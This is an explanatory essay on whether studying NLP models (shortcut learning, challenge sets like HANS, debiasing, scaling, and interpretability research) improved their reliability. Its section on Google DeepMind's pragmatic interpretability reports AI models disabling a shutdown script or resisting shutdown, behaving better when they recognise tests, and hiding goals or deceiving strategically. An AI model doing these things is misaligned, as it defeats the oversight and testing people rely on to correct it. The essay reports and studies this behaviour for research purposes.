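# Did Understanding NLP Models Make Them More Reliable?

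## Background: the faults researchers found and what would count as a lasting gain

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that deals with human language, including translating it, answering questions about it and drawing conclusions from it. Since the mid-2010s most NLP systems have been neural networks, which learn their rules from data instead of having people write them. Developers choose a network's design and training data, and the training process adjusts millions of numerical weights until the outputs match the answers in that data. A high test score doesn't show which rules the network has learned. From 2017 on, a series of studies found that networks that scored nearly as well as people often got their answers from cues that had little to do with what the text meant. Many of the researchers hoped such findings would lead to more reliable systems, ones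 that still answer correctly when the input no longer resembles the training data, but how often that happened is still in dispute.

### Two tasks and five datasets

Much of the evidence comes from two tasks. The first is natural language inference (NLI), in which a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave their paid online workers an example with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" follows from it. "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts it, since the dogs cannot run and sit at once, and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because it may or may not be true. Williams,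 Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, explained that the task is appealing because success should depend almost entirely on a good representation of what sentences mean.

Reading comprehension is the task of using a passage to answer a question. In an example from *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), the passage describes precipitation as condensed water vapour that "falls under gravity", and the question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" To answer "gravity", a reader has to find the right clause and see that "under" introduces a cause there, not a place. The usual score, F1, gives partial credit when a system's answer shares some words with the reference answer.

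Five datasets come up again and again:

- SQuAD holds 107,785 questions that crowdworkers wrote about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Every answer is a stretch of words in the paragraph.
- SNLI, the corpus of Bowman and colleagues, holds 570,152 NLI pairs. The premises are photo captions, and crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses.
- MNLI (or MultiNLI), from Williams and colleagues, holds 433,000 pairs from ten genres of American English, among them telephone calls, government reports and fiction. Only five of the genres occur in the training data, so the test can include unfamiliar ones.
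- HANS, from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, is an NLI test of 30,000 items built from sentence templates. In half of them, a superficial matching rule gives the wrong answer.
- ANLI, from *Adversarial NLI* (2019) by Nie, Williams and colleagues, holds about 169,000 NLI items from three rounds in which people tried to fool the strongest model available.

SQuAD, SNLI and MNLI supplied both the training data and the standard tests. SNLI and MNLI were still in use in 2024, when *Lost in Inference* tested large language models on them. HANS is a challenge set, a test set built so that a particular shortcut gives wrong answers.

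ANLI, by contrast, let workers look for any weakness rather than one chosen in advance. A worker received a passage and a label, wrote a hypothesis to fit, and saw at once how the model classified it. If the model got it right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other people then checked the label. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new items and had workers try to fool it.

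### From a pattern in the data to a rule in the model

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the premise "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The actor encouraged the lawyer". The hypothesis does not follow, because the two people have swapped roles. The sentences share every content word, so a system that answers "entailment" whenever it finds such overlap will get this pair wrong.

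A network that treats word overlap as a sign of entailment will get many other pairs right. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs with complete word overlap in the MNLI training set that were entailments, and 261 that were not. Even those 261 did little to correct the rule, because in 133 of them the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked (premise "I don't care", hypothesis "I care"). A network could handle these by adding a crude rule about negation and keeping the one about overlap.

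The link between shared words and the label "entailment" is a spurious correlation, which means a feature of the data accompanies the right answer without being a reason for it. Researchers call the correlation a dataset artifact when it comes from how people wrote or collected the dataset. A shortcut is the decision rule that a model learns from such correlations, and it fails where they do not hold. Distinguishing artifacts in the data from shortcuts in the model matters because a dataset can contain an artifact that some models never learn, and because cleaning the data and changing the model are different repairs.

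Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, traced several artifacts to the workers' instructions. People who have to quickly invent three hypotheses fall back on habits. One easy way to write an entailed sentence is to delete words from the premise, and 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses in SNLI consist wholly of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Workers used "nobody" or "no" to write contradictions, and added a purpose or a cause to write neutral sentences. The sample answer about the dogs seems to have influenced workers too, since "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most strongly tied to entailment in SNLI.

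Together, these clues let a simple text classifier that never saw the premise pick the right label for 67% of SNLI test items and about 53% of MNLI items. Always guessing the most common label gives about 35%. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, a 2024 paper, found such clues in NLI data written by language models instead of people, where classifiers could also guess labels without the premise.

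Ordinary testing does not catch this, because researchers usually split one dataset at random into a training part and a test part, so any correlation in one also holds in the other. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but dropped to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned their positions. Only out-of-distribution data, which comes from a different source or follows a different pattern than the training data, can show whether a model has learned the intended rule or one that gives the same answers on familiar cases.

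Researchers tried two main kinds of repair. Adversarial training expands a model's training data with examples made to fool it. Debiasing changes the training objective or the data so that the model relies less on a known or suspected shortcut, for instance by giving less weight to items that a classifier gets right without seeing the premise. Neither is straightforward. Gururangan and colleagues pointed out that deleting every contradiction containing the word "no" would leave the word mostly in entailed and neutral items, which is a new artifact.

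### Two kinds of understanding

All the findings so far come from behavioural diagnosis, in which researchers vary a model's inputs and watch its answers to learn how it fails. The method needs no access to the model's internals. McCoy and colleagues counted this as an advantage, since HANS could test a system of hand-written logical rules as easily as a neural network. The weakness is that a model's behaviour is not enough to establish how it produces its answers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two models can give identical answers while one relies on sound features and the other on brittle ones, and the difference may not show until something fails in use.

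Other researchers examine a network's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the network processes a sentence. They train a probe, which is a small classifier, to predict a property of the text from those activations. For example, they might take a network built to judge whether a review is favourable and train a probe to tell nouns from verbs. If the probe succeeds, the network's activations contain information about parts of speech.

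*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains why it is less clear how much a probe's success shows about the network. The probe may have learned the task itself. To check, Hewitt and Liang gave probes randomly assigned labels, which a probe can match only by memorising them, and compared the scores on real and random labels. Some powerful probes did well on both. A deeper problem is that a network may contain information without using it. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, had done well on grammar tests that require telling subjects from objects, yet a version trained on MNLI failed every HANS item in which the subject and object were swapped.

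Mechanistic interpretability explains a model's behaviour by its internal components and computations. Researchers use the term loosely. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four uses, from a strict sense that requires a causal account to a broad one that covers any interpretability research. Barez and colleagues require that the work engage with the model's internals and intervene on them, for example by switching a component off or overwriting its activations, to establish what causes what. A probe alone does not qualify, but it becomes part of a mechanistic study when researchers use its results to alter the activations and then check whether the behaviour changes.

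In a standard example, a language model reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". Researchers explained the prediction by components that work together. Some locate an earlier "A", and others attend to whatever came after it. This explains a small part of the model's behaviour, but using the explanation to improve the model takes a further step. Barez and colleagues say the common assumption that mechanistic understanding leads directly to safer systems is largely untested.

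### Four generations of models

The models changed while researchers were studying them. In 2017 the leading systems were task-specific networks, such as BiDAF and Match-LSTM for SQuAD or ESIM for NLI. Researchers trained each one almost entirely on a single dataset, so an artifact in that dataset could shape much of what the network learned.

Pretrained encoders followed in 2018. The best known is BERT, which its developers first trained on a very large body of text to fill in missing words and judge whether one sentence came after another. Researchers then fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on a dataset such as MNLI or SQuAD. RoBERTa, one of the models that ANLI's workers had to fool, is a stronger version of the same design.

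From GPT-3 in 2020 onward, users of large language models began to describe the task in a written prompt, sometimes with a few solved examples, instead of changing the model's weights. This affected repairs because many debiasing methods act during fine-tuning on a single dataset, a stage that a prompted model may not have. Users also found that they could ask a model to work step by step before answering. Yuan and colleagues included this technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, in their tests.

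Since late 2024, beginning with OpenAI's o1, developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer, even when the user doesn't ask them to.

Each change came with several others, which makes their effects hard to separate. "Scale" can mean larger models, more computing power for training, or more (and more varied) training data, and the three have mostly grown together. McCoy and colleagues faced this problem as early as 2019, when BERT did somewhat less badly on HANS than older networks. They could not rule out that BERT did better because of the amount of text it was trained on rather than its design.

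### What a gain has to survive

Changing a model's training can raise its score on a test built to expose a fault without fixing the fault. Jia and Liang (2017) reported an early example in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They retrained a network on paragraphs with a misleading sentence at the end, and it then coped with such paragraphs. When they moved the sentence to the front and changed the decoy answers, it failed almost as badly as before.

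Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, developed a method for testing this worry. They took models that did badly on a challenge set, trained them further on a small number of examples from it, and measured them again on both the challenge set and the original test. If the gap between the two scores closes and the original score holds, the original training data probably lacked variety. If neither score changes, the model itself has a weakness. If the original score falls, the challenge set probably has a pattern that conflicts with the original data.

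All three results occurred. One challenge set added "and true is true" to MNLI hypotheses, and another added "and false is not true". On both, 100 examples were enough for ESIM to close more than 90% of the gap. On misspelled text, extra examples barely helped.

One challenge set was meant to test reasoning about numbers. ESIM closed the whole performance gap after training on 100 examples, which is far too few to learn arithmetic from, and its score on ordinary MNLI items dropped. The researchers then examined the challenge set and found that three simple rules scored above 80% on it. About a third of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were neutral. The set was built to expose shortcuts, but it contained one that the network could learn from a few examples.

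A rise on the exposing test is therefore compatible with a better model, with a narrow patch, and with a new shortcut in place of the old one. To tell these apart, and to tell a lasting gain from a passing one, three questions apply to every case:

1. Did the gain hold on tests other than the one that exposed the fault?
2. Did it still add anything to the next generation of models?
3. Did it reach systems people use?

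The other tests need to differ in more than wording. They should involve the same weakness in sentences that the repair's designers did not have in mind, and the repair should not make performance on ordinary items much worse.

To test whether a repair still helps the next generation of models, researchers need to compare a newer model with the repair to the same model without it. Even a sound method that helped every earlier network is no longer useful if ordinary training now gives the same result. But a newer model's high score on an old test does not prove that the weakness is gone, since the model may fail on a different version of the test.

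Use in real systems is the hardest to establish, because companies seldom publish in full how they train their models. It also matters what was adopted, since a test can stay in use after every repair it inspired has been dropped. Yuan and colleagues built a set of tests for large language models in 2024, and three of its six shortcut tests came from HANS, which was then five years old. That is a lasting contribution to how researchers measure reliability, but it doesn't show whether any model became more reliable as a result.

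## The view that understanding helped, and the demand that it beat simpler fixes

The best-documented argument for studying NLP models is that it helps indirectly. A paper showing that a network relies on matching words rather than on what sentences mean may not fix anything, but people who read it may choose different problems, run different tests and build different methods. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tried to measure that influence in *From Insights to Actions*, responding to a complaint that such work describes models without helping anyone build better ones.

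They defined "interpretability and analysis" research broadly, as any work that aims at a deeper understanding of how NLP systems behave or how they work inside. This includes probing, mechanistic interpretability, and behavioural diagnosis of the kind that produced HANS. A favourable result therefore can't show which kind of analysis was responsible.

### Citations, opinions and hand-sorted papers

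Mosbach and colleagues collected every paper published from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading NLP conferences. They added the papers these cited and the papers that cited them, for a citation graph of 185,384 papers. Only the conference papers had official topic labels, so the researchers trained a classifier to label the rest from their titles and abstracts. In two checks, it correctly told analysis papers from others 78% and 88% of the time.

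If you pick an analysis paper and a machine translation paper from 2023 at random from this graph, there is a 57.1% chance that the analysis paper has more citations. Most citations to analysis papers came from papers on other topics. Analysis papers were also unusually likely to lie on the shortest chain of citations between two other papers, a common measure of how central a paper is. Only papers on large language models scored higher.

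The survey ran from March to June 2024 and drew 138 responses, 61% of them from people who did not work on analysis. All but five respondents called analysis work important. Among those who did not work on it, 60% said it had given them research ideas, and 65% said it had changed their picture of what models can and cannot do. Most respondents agreed that progress in NLP since 2019 would have been slower without analysis work, though not impossible.

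People who did analysis themselves, or read more of it than of other topics, rated its effect on progress lower than other respondents did. They may know it better. Mosbach and colleagues also suggest that insiders judge by the average paper, while outsiders have mostly read the famous ones. Opinions also varied by subfield. Of the respondents, 72% called analysis very important for research on bias, and 63% for research on reasoning. The worst result among the five subfields in the survey was for engineering large language models, where 31% thought analysis was not important. Of these subfields, it is the closest to building the systems people use.

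Two of the researchers then sorted 585 papers by theme, based on their titles and abstracts. The largest group held 456 papers on topics other than analysis. Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, had labeled each of them as drawing heavily on at least one of the ten most-cited analysis papers. Over a third of the 456 proposed new methods. For instance, some papers that propose new ways to prompt a model with solved examples cite a study of what those examples contribute. Mosbach and colleagues present such papers as counterexamples to the claim that analysis does not influence how people improve models, and the claim is sweeping enough that these examples refute it.

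They also looked at the 50 most cited papers outside analysis, mostly datasets, models and methods that others build on. Semantic Scholar labelled 22 of them as strongly linked to some piece of analysis, while the other 28 had no such link. The researchers concluded that papers this highly cited acknowledge analysis, but that analysis probably doesn't drive them.

### What a measure of influence leaves out

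None of these figures measures how well a model performs. A paper counts in favour of analysis if it draws heavily on analysis work and proposes a method, whether or not the method helps. For example, a paper proposing a debiasing technique that raises a network's score on HANS would count just the same if the gain vanished on other tests, or if the next pretrained model made the technique unnecessary.

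The figure of one third also lacks a comparison with papers that analysis didn't influence. That comparison matters because many NLP papers propose new methods whatever they cite. Some of the influence also comes through tests rather than ideas for repairs. For example, some of the new methods aim to reduce social bias, and the analysis they cite consists of datasets for measuring stereotypes. As with HANS, wide use of such a test doesn't show that models improved.

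The opinions have other problems. Mosbach and colleagues deliberately left "progress" undefined, so respondents could have had benchmark scores, scientific knowledge or reliability in mind. PhD students made up 41% of the sample, and only one respondent was an industry practitioner who did not do research. One person objected that the questions were absolute, since research can have some positive effect without being the best use of limited time. The researchers answered that the best use "lies in the eye of the beholder", but anyone deciding which research to fund still has to judge what the best use is.

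The study may also understate the influence of analysis. Its starting set leaves out the big machine learning conferences and the blog posts where much mechanistic interpretability work first appears. Citations also don't show what engineers at companies changed after reading a paper. But even a complete record of influence could not replace a comparison of models with and without the repair.

### Judging understanding by what it lets people do

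The complaint persisted. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) wrote that success stories were multiplying but people in the field still met with anything from scepticism to dismissal. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), including Marius Mosbach and Mor Geva from the citation study, set a stricter standard in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They interpreted the citation evidence as showing a mainly conceptual impact, because most citations don't credit the cited work with changing how anyone trains, designs or evaluates a model. That goes slightly beyond the 2024 data, which sorted citations only into background, methods and results, though background was the most common.

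By their definition, interpretability work is actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability. An action is a decision that people make in response to the insight and would not have made otherwise. If a company would have bought more varied training data anyway, a study explaining why the old data failed did not lead to an action, even if the company's researchers often cite it.

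Orgad and colleagues grade interpretability work on two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, and validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. In natural language inference (NLI), for example, a remark that a finding could make models more robust has neither. Suppose instead that a paper proposes giving less weight to training examples that a classifier labels correctly without seeing the premise, and provides a formula for the weights. That proposal is concrete but untested. It gains validation when someone trains a model that way and shows an improvement that matters to people outside interpretability.

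Work that scores low on both dimensions can still prove useful later. In 2021 Geva and colleagues described certain layers of a language model as a kind of memory, in which patterns in the text retrieve stored information. They recommended no specific action, but other researchers later used the idea to build and test methods for editing what a model has stored. Orgad and colleagues consider such exploratory work essential and don't ask every paper to end in an application. But they think the field rewards applications too little, since reviewers may dismiss them as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submissions had at least one reviewer who found them not actionable enough.

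Orgad and colleagues' toughest demand is that an interpretability method beat what an engineer would try first, such as a better prompt or some fine-tuning. They count only its margin over these simpler methods as its value. They call it "grading on a curve" when researchers test an interpretability method only against other interpretability methods, as often happens. When the task is to steer what a model writes, the simpler methods have often done better. Orgad and colleagues also ask whether a finding holds across models and variations of the input, and whether an intervention leaves unrelated abilities intact.

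These tests are a much better guide to reliability than a citation count, but a method could pass all of them and still contribute nothing to the next generation of models.

### The turn at Google DeepMind

In December 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that progress had disappointed them and that most existing techniques struggled with large models that reason at length and act over many steps. They also wrote that models had begun to show behaviour that safety researchers used to discuss mostly in theory, so researchers could now study it directly.

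Their main example comes from another company, Anthropic, which had tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what developers intend. The rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

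Nanda and colleagues conclude that a very incomplete understanding was enough. They add that researchers have to check for side effects, since the subtraction might have caused the bad behaviour, though they doubt that it did. The subtraction repaired a test, which let Sonnet's developers see more of how the model behaved but did not improve that behaviour.

The team is most concerned about models that do not exist yet, so it works with proxy tasks. A project starts from a real goal, such as models not acting differently when someone tests them. The researchers then choose a measurable task on a current model, such as suppressing its awareness of a particular set of tests. The task is a good proxy if success on it would change their minds about how close the goal is.

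The team came to this view partly through its own work on sparse autoencoders. These networks re-express a model's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature matches a recognisable concept. For months the team tracked how faithfully the autoencoders reproduced the activations. The error shrank, but it was unclear what use that was. Nanda (2025) said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the change, that he had not learned much in the first half of 2024. The autoencoders' usefulness became clearer once the team tried to apply them. They were good at suggesting hypotheses no one had thought of, but simpler tools beat them when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

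The team's other rule is to try the simplest methods first and develop something new only when they fail. The simple methods include rewriting the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, training a probe, and adding or subtracting activations as in the Sonnet case. The team followed this rule when Gemini 2.5 Pro, working through maths problems in a test environment, sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. The researchers read its reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. They changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown did, and the model then always complied.

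This diagnosis was behavioural, as with HANS, and did not require looking inside the network. As is usual with this method, the explanation may not carry over to other models, since the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

A year after the DeepMind announcement, Anthropic's interpretability team had moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that the team had shifted from a long-term attempt to fully understand neural networks towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The shift came more from need than from disappointment. Anthropic has had real incidents of unwanted behaviour to investigate, and newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only that reasoning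 may miss more. This also affects the simplest-first rule, because reading the reasoning is one of the simple methods. If it becomes less informative, methods that examine activations can outperform it more easily.

### Two defences of deeper understanding

Some respondents to the 2024 survey rejected the idea of measuring impact. "It's cool! That's enough for me," one wrote. David Bau, who leads an interpretability lab, made a fuller case for that attitude in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). The essay began as a talk at a workshop where he had to give his opinion of the DeepMind announcement.

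He answered with a story about glass. By 1600, craftsmen in Murano, Venice, were grinding fine glass into spectacles, which had enormous practical value. In 1609 Galileo used Murano glass to build a telescope and showed the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles away. The senators saw its military potential and doubled his salary. Galileo then pointed the telescope at the sky, where there was no practical problem to solve, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

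Bau does not object to practical work. He lists three purposes for interpretability: catching models whose outputs differ from what they represent internally, helping people learn from AI and keep understanding the world, and answering scientific questions such as what thinking is. He considers helping people the most important, but his essay defends the science.

Orgad and colleagues read Bau as saying that no one yet knows which techniques will turn out useful, and they don't disagree. Bau goes further in his essay. He thinks people should pursue these questions even if there is no practical reason to answer them. In that part of his argument he isn't claiming that curiosity makes models more reliable, so evidence about reliability can't refute it.

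The story is weaker as an argument about what curiosity produces. It describes one famous success and leaves out the curious people who found nothing, and the telescope was already known to be useful on ships. A reader also objected that Galileo had long been working on the major scientific disputes of his time, so his curiosity was hardly idle. Bau agreed that some questions matter more than others and edited the essay.

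Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research might produce the most important breakthroughs, and they want part of the field to do it. Their claim is about the next researcher choosing a project. Many researchers find curiosity-driven science the most appealing kind, so Nanda and colleagues expect that the field already does too much of it relative to its value. They suggest exploring freely for a fixed period, with two weeks as an ambitious target, and then looking for a task that would show whether the insight is real.

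Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the aim of complete understanding on practical grounds. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also from December 2025, he compares a fix that works for unknown reasons to switching settings in broken software until it runs again. No one can tell when such a fix will stop working. People who know why a method works are more likely to see which changes to a model would break it. If Gao is right, deep understanding should help most with the gains that are hardest to secure, those that survive a change of models. He gives a reason to expect this benefit but no evidence that it has occurred. One commenter doubted that full understanding is possible, because a model absorbs more of the world's detail than a person could hold.

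### When the score improves and nobody learns anything

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (Yogesh, 2026) objects that the DeepMind approach combines the drawbacks of two others. Interpretability work can be judged on understanding, meaning whether anyone learned how a model represents or computes something, or on intervention, meaning whether a chosen metric improved. A project can do well on one and badly on the other. The pragmatic approach is supposed to keep both criteria, but Yogesh expects that in practice only intervention will decide which projects continue. Researchers who study internals would have to do extra work and still compete with people who treat the model as a black box. The surviving projects would be those that improved the metric, and they might have taught nobody anything.

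Yogesh's example is natural language autoencoders, a method Anthropic published in May 2026 that trains Claude to translate its activations into readable text. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that no one can tell which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and that the translation could describe structure that isn't there. Someone using the method to monitor a model might then read that the model suspects a test when nothing in its activations represents that suspicion. Yogesh does not estimate how often this happens, so the example shows only that such errors are possible.

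Nanda and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection, because a proxy task can itself test understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who had not been told the goal tried to discover it. A simpler test is to predict what a particular change will do to a model, and then check. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) want to hold all interpretability methods to a similar standard, requiring their claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A researcher whose surprising prediction turns out to be right has a result on both of Yogesh's scores.

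Researchers may still be tempted to choose easy tasks. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that undisciplined pragmatists can claim success on easy proxies while avoiding harder questions about generalisation. Nanda and colleagues themselves give the example of a lie detector that works only when a model openly writes that it should lie. It would score perfectly on a badly made test but miss strategic deception. ESIM's quick success on the challenge set about numbers was likewise success on an easy proxy.

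Gao would rather measure understanding directly. Researchers who believe they have found the components behind a behaviour can disable everything else in the network and see whether the behaviour persists. He says every current technique scores zero on the strongest existing tests of this kind, so researchers use weaker ones. A better prompt can't outscore the research on such a test, which protects the research from the selection that worries Yogesh. But a high score wouldn't show that any model had become more reliable.

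Barez and colleagues distinguish six research programmes within interpretability, including the pragmatic one, and hold that none is best for every purpose. If the purpose is reliability, it is hard to avoid comparing interpretability with simpler fixes. The fair comparison is with whatever developers would have done otherwise, which might be scaling up the model rather than writing a better prompt. Among the survey respondents who did not find analysis useful for their own work, a common opinion was that good NLP models need only scale and performance, and that analysis matters for understanding models but not for building them.

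## The view that larger models and more data did the work

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a famous essay by a pioneer of reinforcement learning, supports the survey respondents who thought that good NLP models need only scale. Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that the methods that work best in the long run are general ones that can exploit ever cheaper computing power. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he writes, researchers first built in what they knew about the subject. This helped for a while, but then progress levelled off, and methods based on search or learning did better. In speech recognition, for instance, statistical models outperformed systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

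The essay does not mention reliability. A program can beat the world chess champion and still fail on inputs unlike any it has processed. Sutton also objects to building human knowledge into a system, not to studying models' faults. A challenge set such as HANS tests a model without building anything into it. Debiasing comes closer to what he warns against when researchers write a training rule against a known shortcut. If his lesson extends to such rules, they should help one generation of models and then become unnecessary as computing power and data grow. Sutton did not make that prediction, but it follows naturally from his essay, and researchers can test it.

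Sutton is not sure that language models illustrate the lesson of his essay. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Patel told him that people had used the essay to justify scaling up these models. Sutton agreed that they use massive computation, but called them "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", since they learn from text that people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

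### Pretraining helped more than size did

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) provide better evidence in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*. They trained thirteen models on one kind of text and tested them on another, using seven datasets. Four datasets contained film, restaurant or product reviews, and the others covered reading comprehension, NLI (with MNLI) and judging how similar two sentences are in meaning. The models ranged from a simple one, which only records the words that occur, to BERT and RoBERTa. All the pretrained models were Transformers, the network design behind most language models since 2018.

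On the similarity task, an LSTM, an older type of network, scored 75.7 out of 100 on image captions like those in its training data and 38.3 on video captions. RoBERTa, a pretrained model, scored 94.2 and 94.3. Most of the large drops were in older networks, though these did not always lose more than the pretrained ones, and hardly any model lost much on restaurant reviews. Pretrained models were also better at detecting unfamiliar text. The researchers flagged examples based on a model's confidence in its answers, and set the threshold to catch 95% of out-of-distribution examples. This also flagged about 92% of ordinary examples with the LSTM, and about 30% with the larger version of BERT.

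Model size did not explain the gain, because the larger BERT lost about as much on unfamiliar text as the smaller one. On questions about news articles, the smaller model fell from 53.2% to 46.7% when the articles came from the Daily Mail instead of CNN, and the larger one fell from 67.2% to 59.8%. The larger model still answered many more of the unfamiliar questions correctly, which is what matters to someone using it. RoBERTa had no gap between the two sources, and one of its main differences from the larger BERT is that its developers pretrained it on more text. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation either, because BERT learned from about 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while GloVe, a set of word representations that some of the weaker models used, came from about 840 billion.

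These tests miss an important kind of failure. BERT, trained on telephone conversations from MNLI, did just as well on letters (82.3%, against 81.4% on telephone calls). But crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses for both genres, so a network that relies on their habits can do well on both. These scores are therefore consistent with BERT's failures on HANS. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) found another exception in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, where pretrained models were less robust than older ones when part of the data was noisy.

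In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) compared pretraining and model size with methods designed to make models robust. They tested more than 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts), on SQuAD and 15 other question-answering datasets. For most models, the SQuAD score predicted the average score on the other datasets, so they counted a model as robust only if it scored higher on those datasets than its SQuAD score predicted.

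By that measure, model size had little effect. So did RXF and FreeLB, two methods that train a network on slightly altered versions of its inputs. Models did better than predicted when they answered from a prompt, with a few solved examples or none, instead of being fine-tuned on all of SQuAD. Some GPT models were less robust after fine-tuning on 1,024 examples than after fine-tuning on 16. This is good evidence that general improvement did more than general-purpose robustness methods. It leaves open whether repairs aimed at a particular shortcut work, because neither RXF nor FreeLB targets one.

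### A prompted model against specialised ones

Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) made an early and broad case in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* that a general model with a suitable prompt could beat models trained for robustness. They mostly used a version of GPT-3 called code-davinci-002, with 8 or 16 solved examples in the prompt. On six reading comprehension datasets unlike the ones the examples came from, it averaged an F1 score of 77.2. MADE, a method designed to carry over to new datasets, scored 62.9, and D-Net, a top system from a competition on this problem, scored 69.7. D-Net still scored higher on familiar datasets, at 84.1 to GPT-3's 79.8. GPT-3's average on the unfamiliar datasets did not rise when the solved examples came from those datasets, so it did not need to see the new kind of question first.

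The results on shortcuts are less clear. Si and colleagues emphasise that GPT-3's score fell by only 2.3 points between MNLI and HANS, while RoBERTa's fell by 12. But GPT-3 started from a much lower MNLI score, and RoBERTa was slightly better on HANS itself, at 77.1% against 75.3%. GPT-3 also had two weak spots among the HANS items whose hypothesis does not follow from the premise. It got 96.9% of these items right when the hypothesis merely rearranged the premise's words. It got 53.7% when the hypothesis was an unbroken run of words from the premise ("The judge near the baker slept", "The baker slept"), and 42.2%, which is worse than guessing, when it was a complete clause or phrase from the premise ("If the baker slept, the judge left", "The baker slept").

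On PAWS, a test of whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing, GPT-3 scored 73.7%, while fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa scored about 40%. However, text-davinci-001, an earlier version with 175 billion parameters, scored only 42.4%, so a huge number of parameters was evidently not enough for a high score. Si and colleagues say they do not know whether the prompting, the training data, the training objective or the network's design explains why GPT-3's performance fell only slightly on unfamiliar data.

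Prompts could also correct one fault while causing another. In a test of social bias, GPT-3 was given a prompt deliberately filled with stereotyped answers, and it correctly declined to guess on only 2.6% of questions that lacked the necessary information. Adding an instruction to treat people equally and not make assumptions raised this to 96.6%, but accuracy on questions that did have a clear answer fell from 97.3% to 51.5%. A more balanced set of examples avoided most of this trade-off.

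### Old failures cited as current ones

Samuel Bowman, who helped create SNLI and MNLI, argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) that progress of this kind is easy to miss. He complained that researchers kept citing failures of weak or outdated models as facts about current ones. His main example is Jia and Liang's 2017 test, which added misleading sentences to SQuAD paragraphs. The best system in that study scored 81 on the original paragraphs and 39 on the altered ones. By 2019 the pretrained model XLNet scored 89 and 69, halving the error rate on the altered paragraphs. It still lost 20 points, so the weakness had shrunk but not disappeared. Papers published in 2020 still cited the 2017 result as if it described deep learning in general.

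Bowman attributes part of the problem to researchers analyzing older models. He randomly sampled ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT. A reader of this literature will therefore compare the successes of new models with the failures of old ones. On one test of commonsense reasoning, for example, BERT scored slightly below chance, while DeBERTa, a later model of similar design, scored 96%.

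Bowman also objects to how people cite tests such as ANLI. Workers write items that fool a particular model, so that model must score zero on them, and similar models will do badly whatever their general ability. Since people often disagree about NLI labels, someone could even build such a test to fool a careful human reader. He asks anyone who reports a failure to state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a model like it.

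He still thinks analysis is worthwhile. He wants tools that make it easy to repeat an analysis on new models, and he sees no reason to believe that larger scale will satisfactorily resolve social bias. He writes that if warnings about catastrophic risks from AI are valid, NLP should favour interpretability, control and evaluation over scaling.

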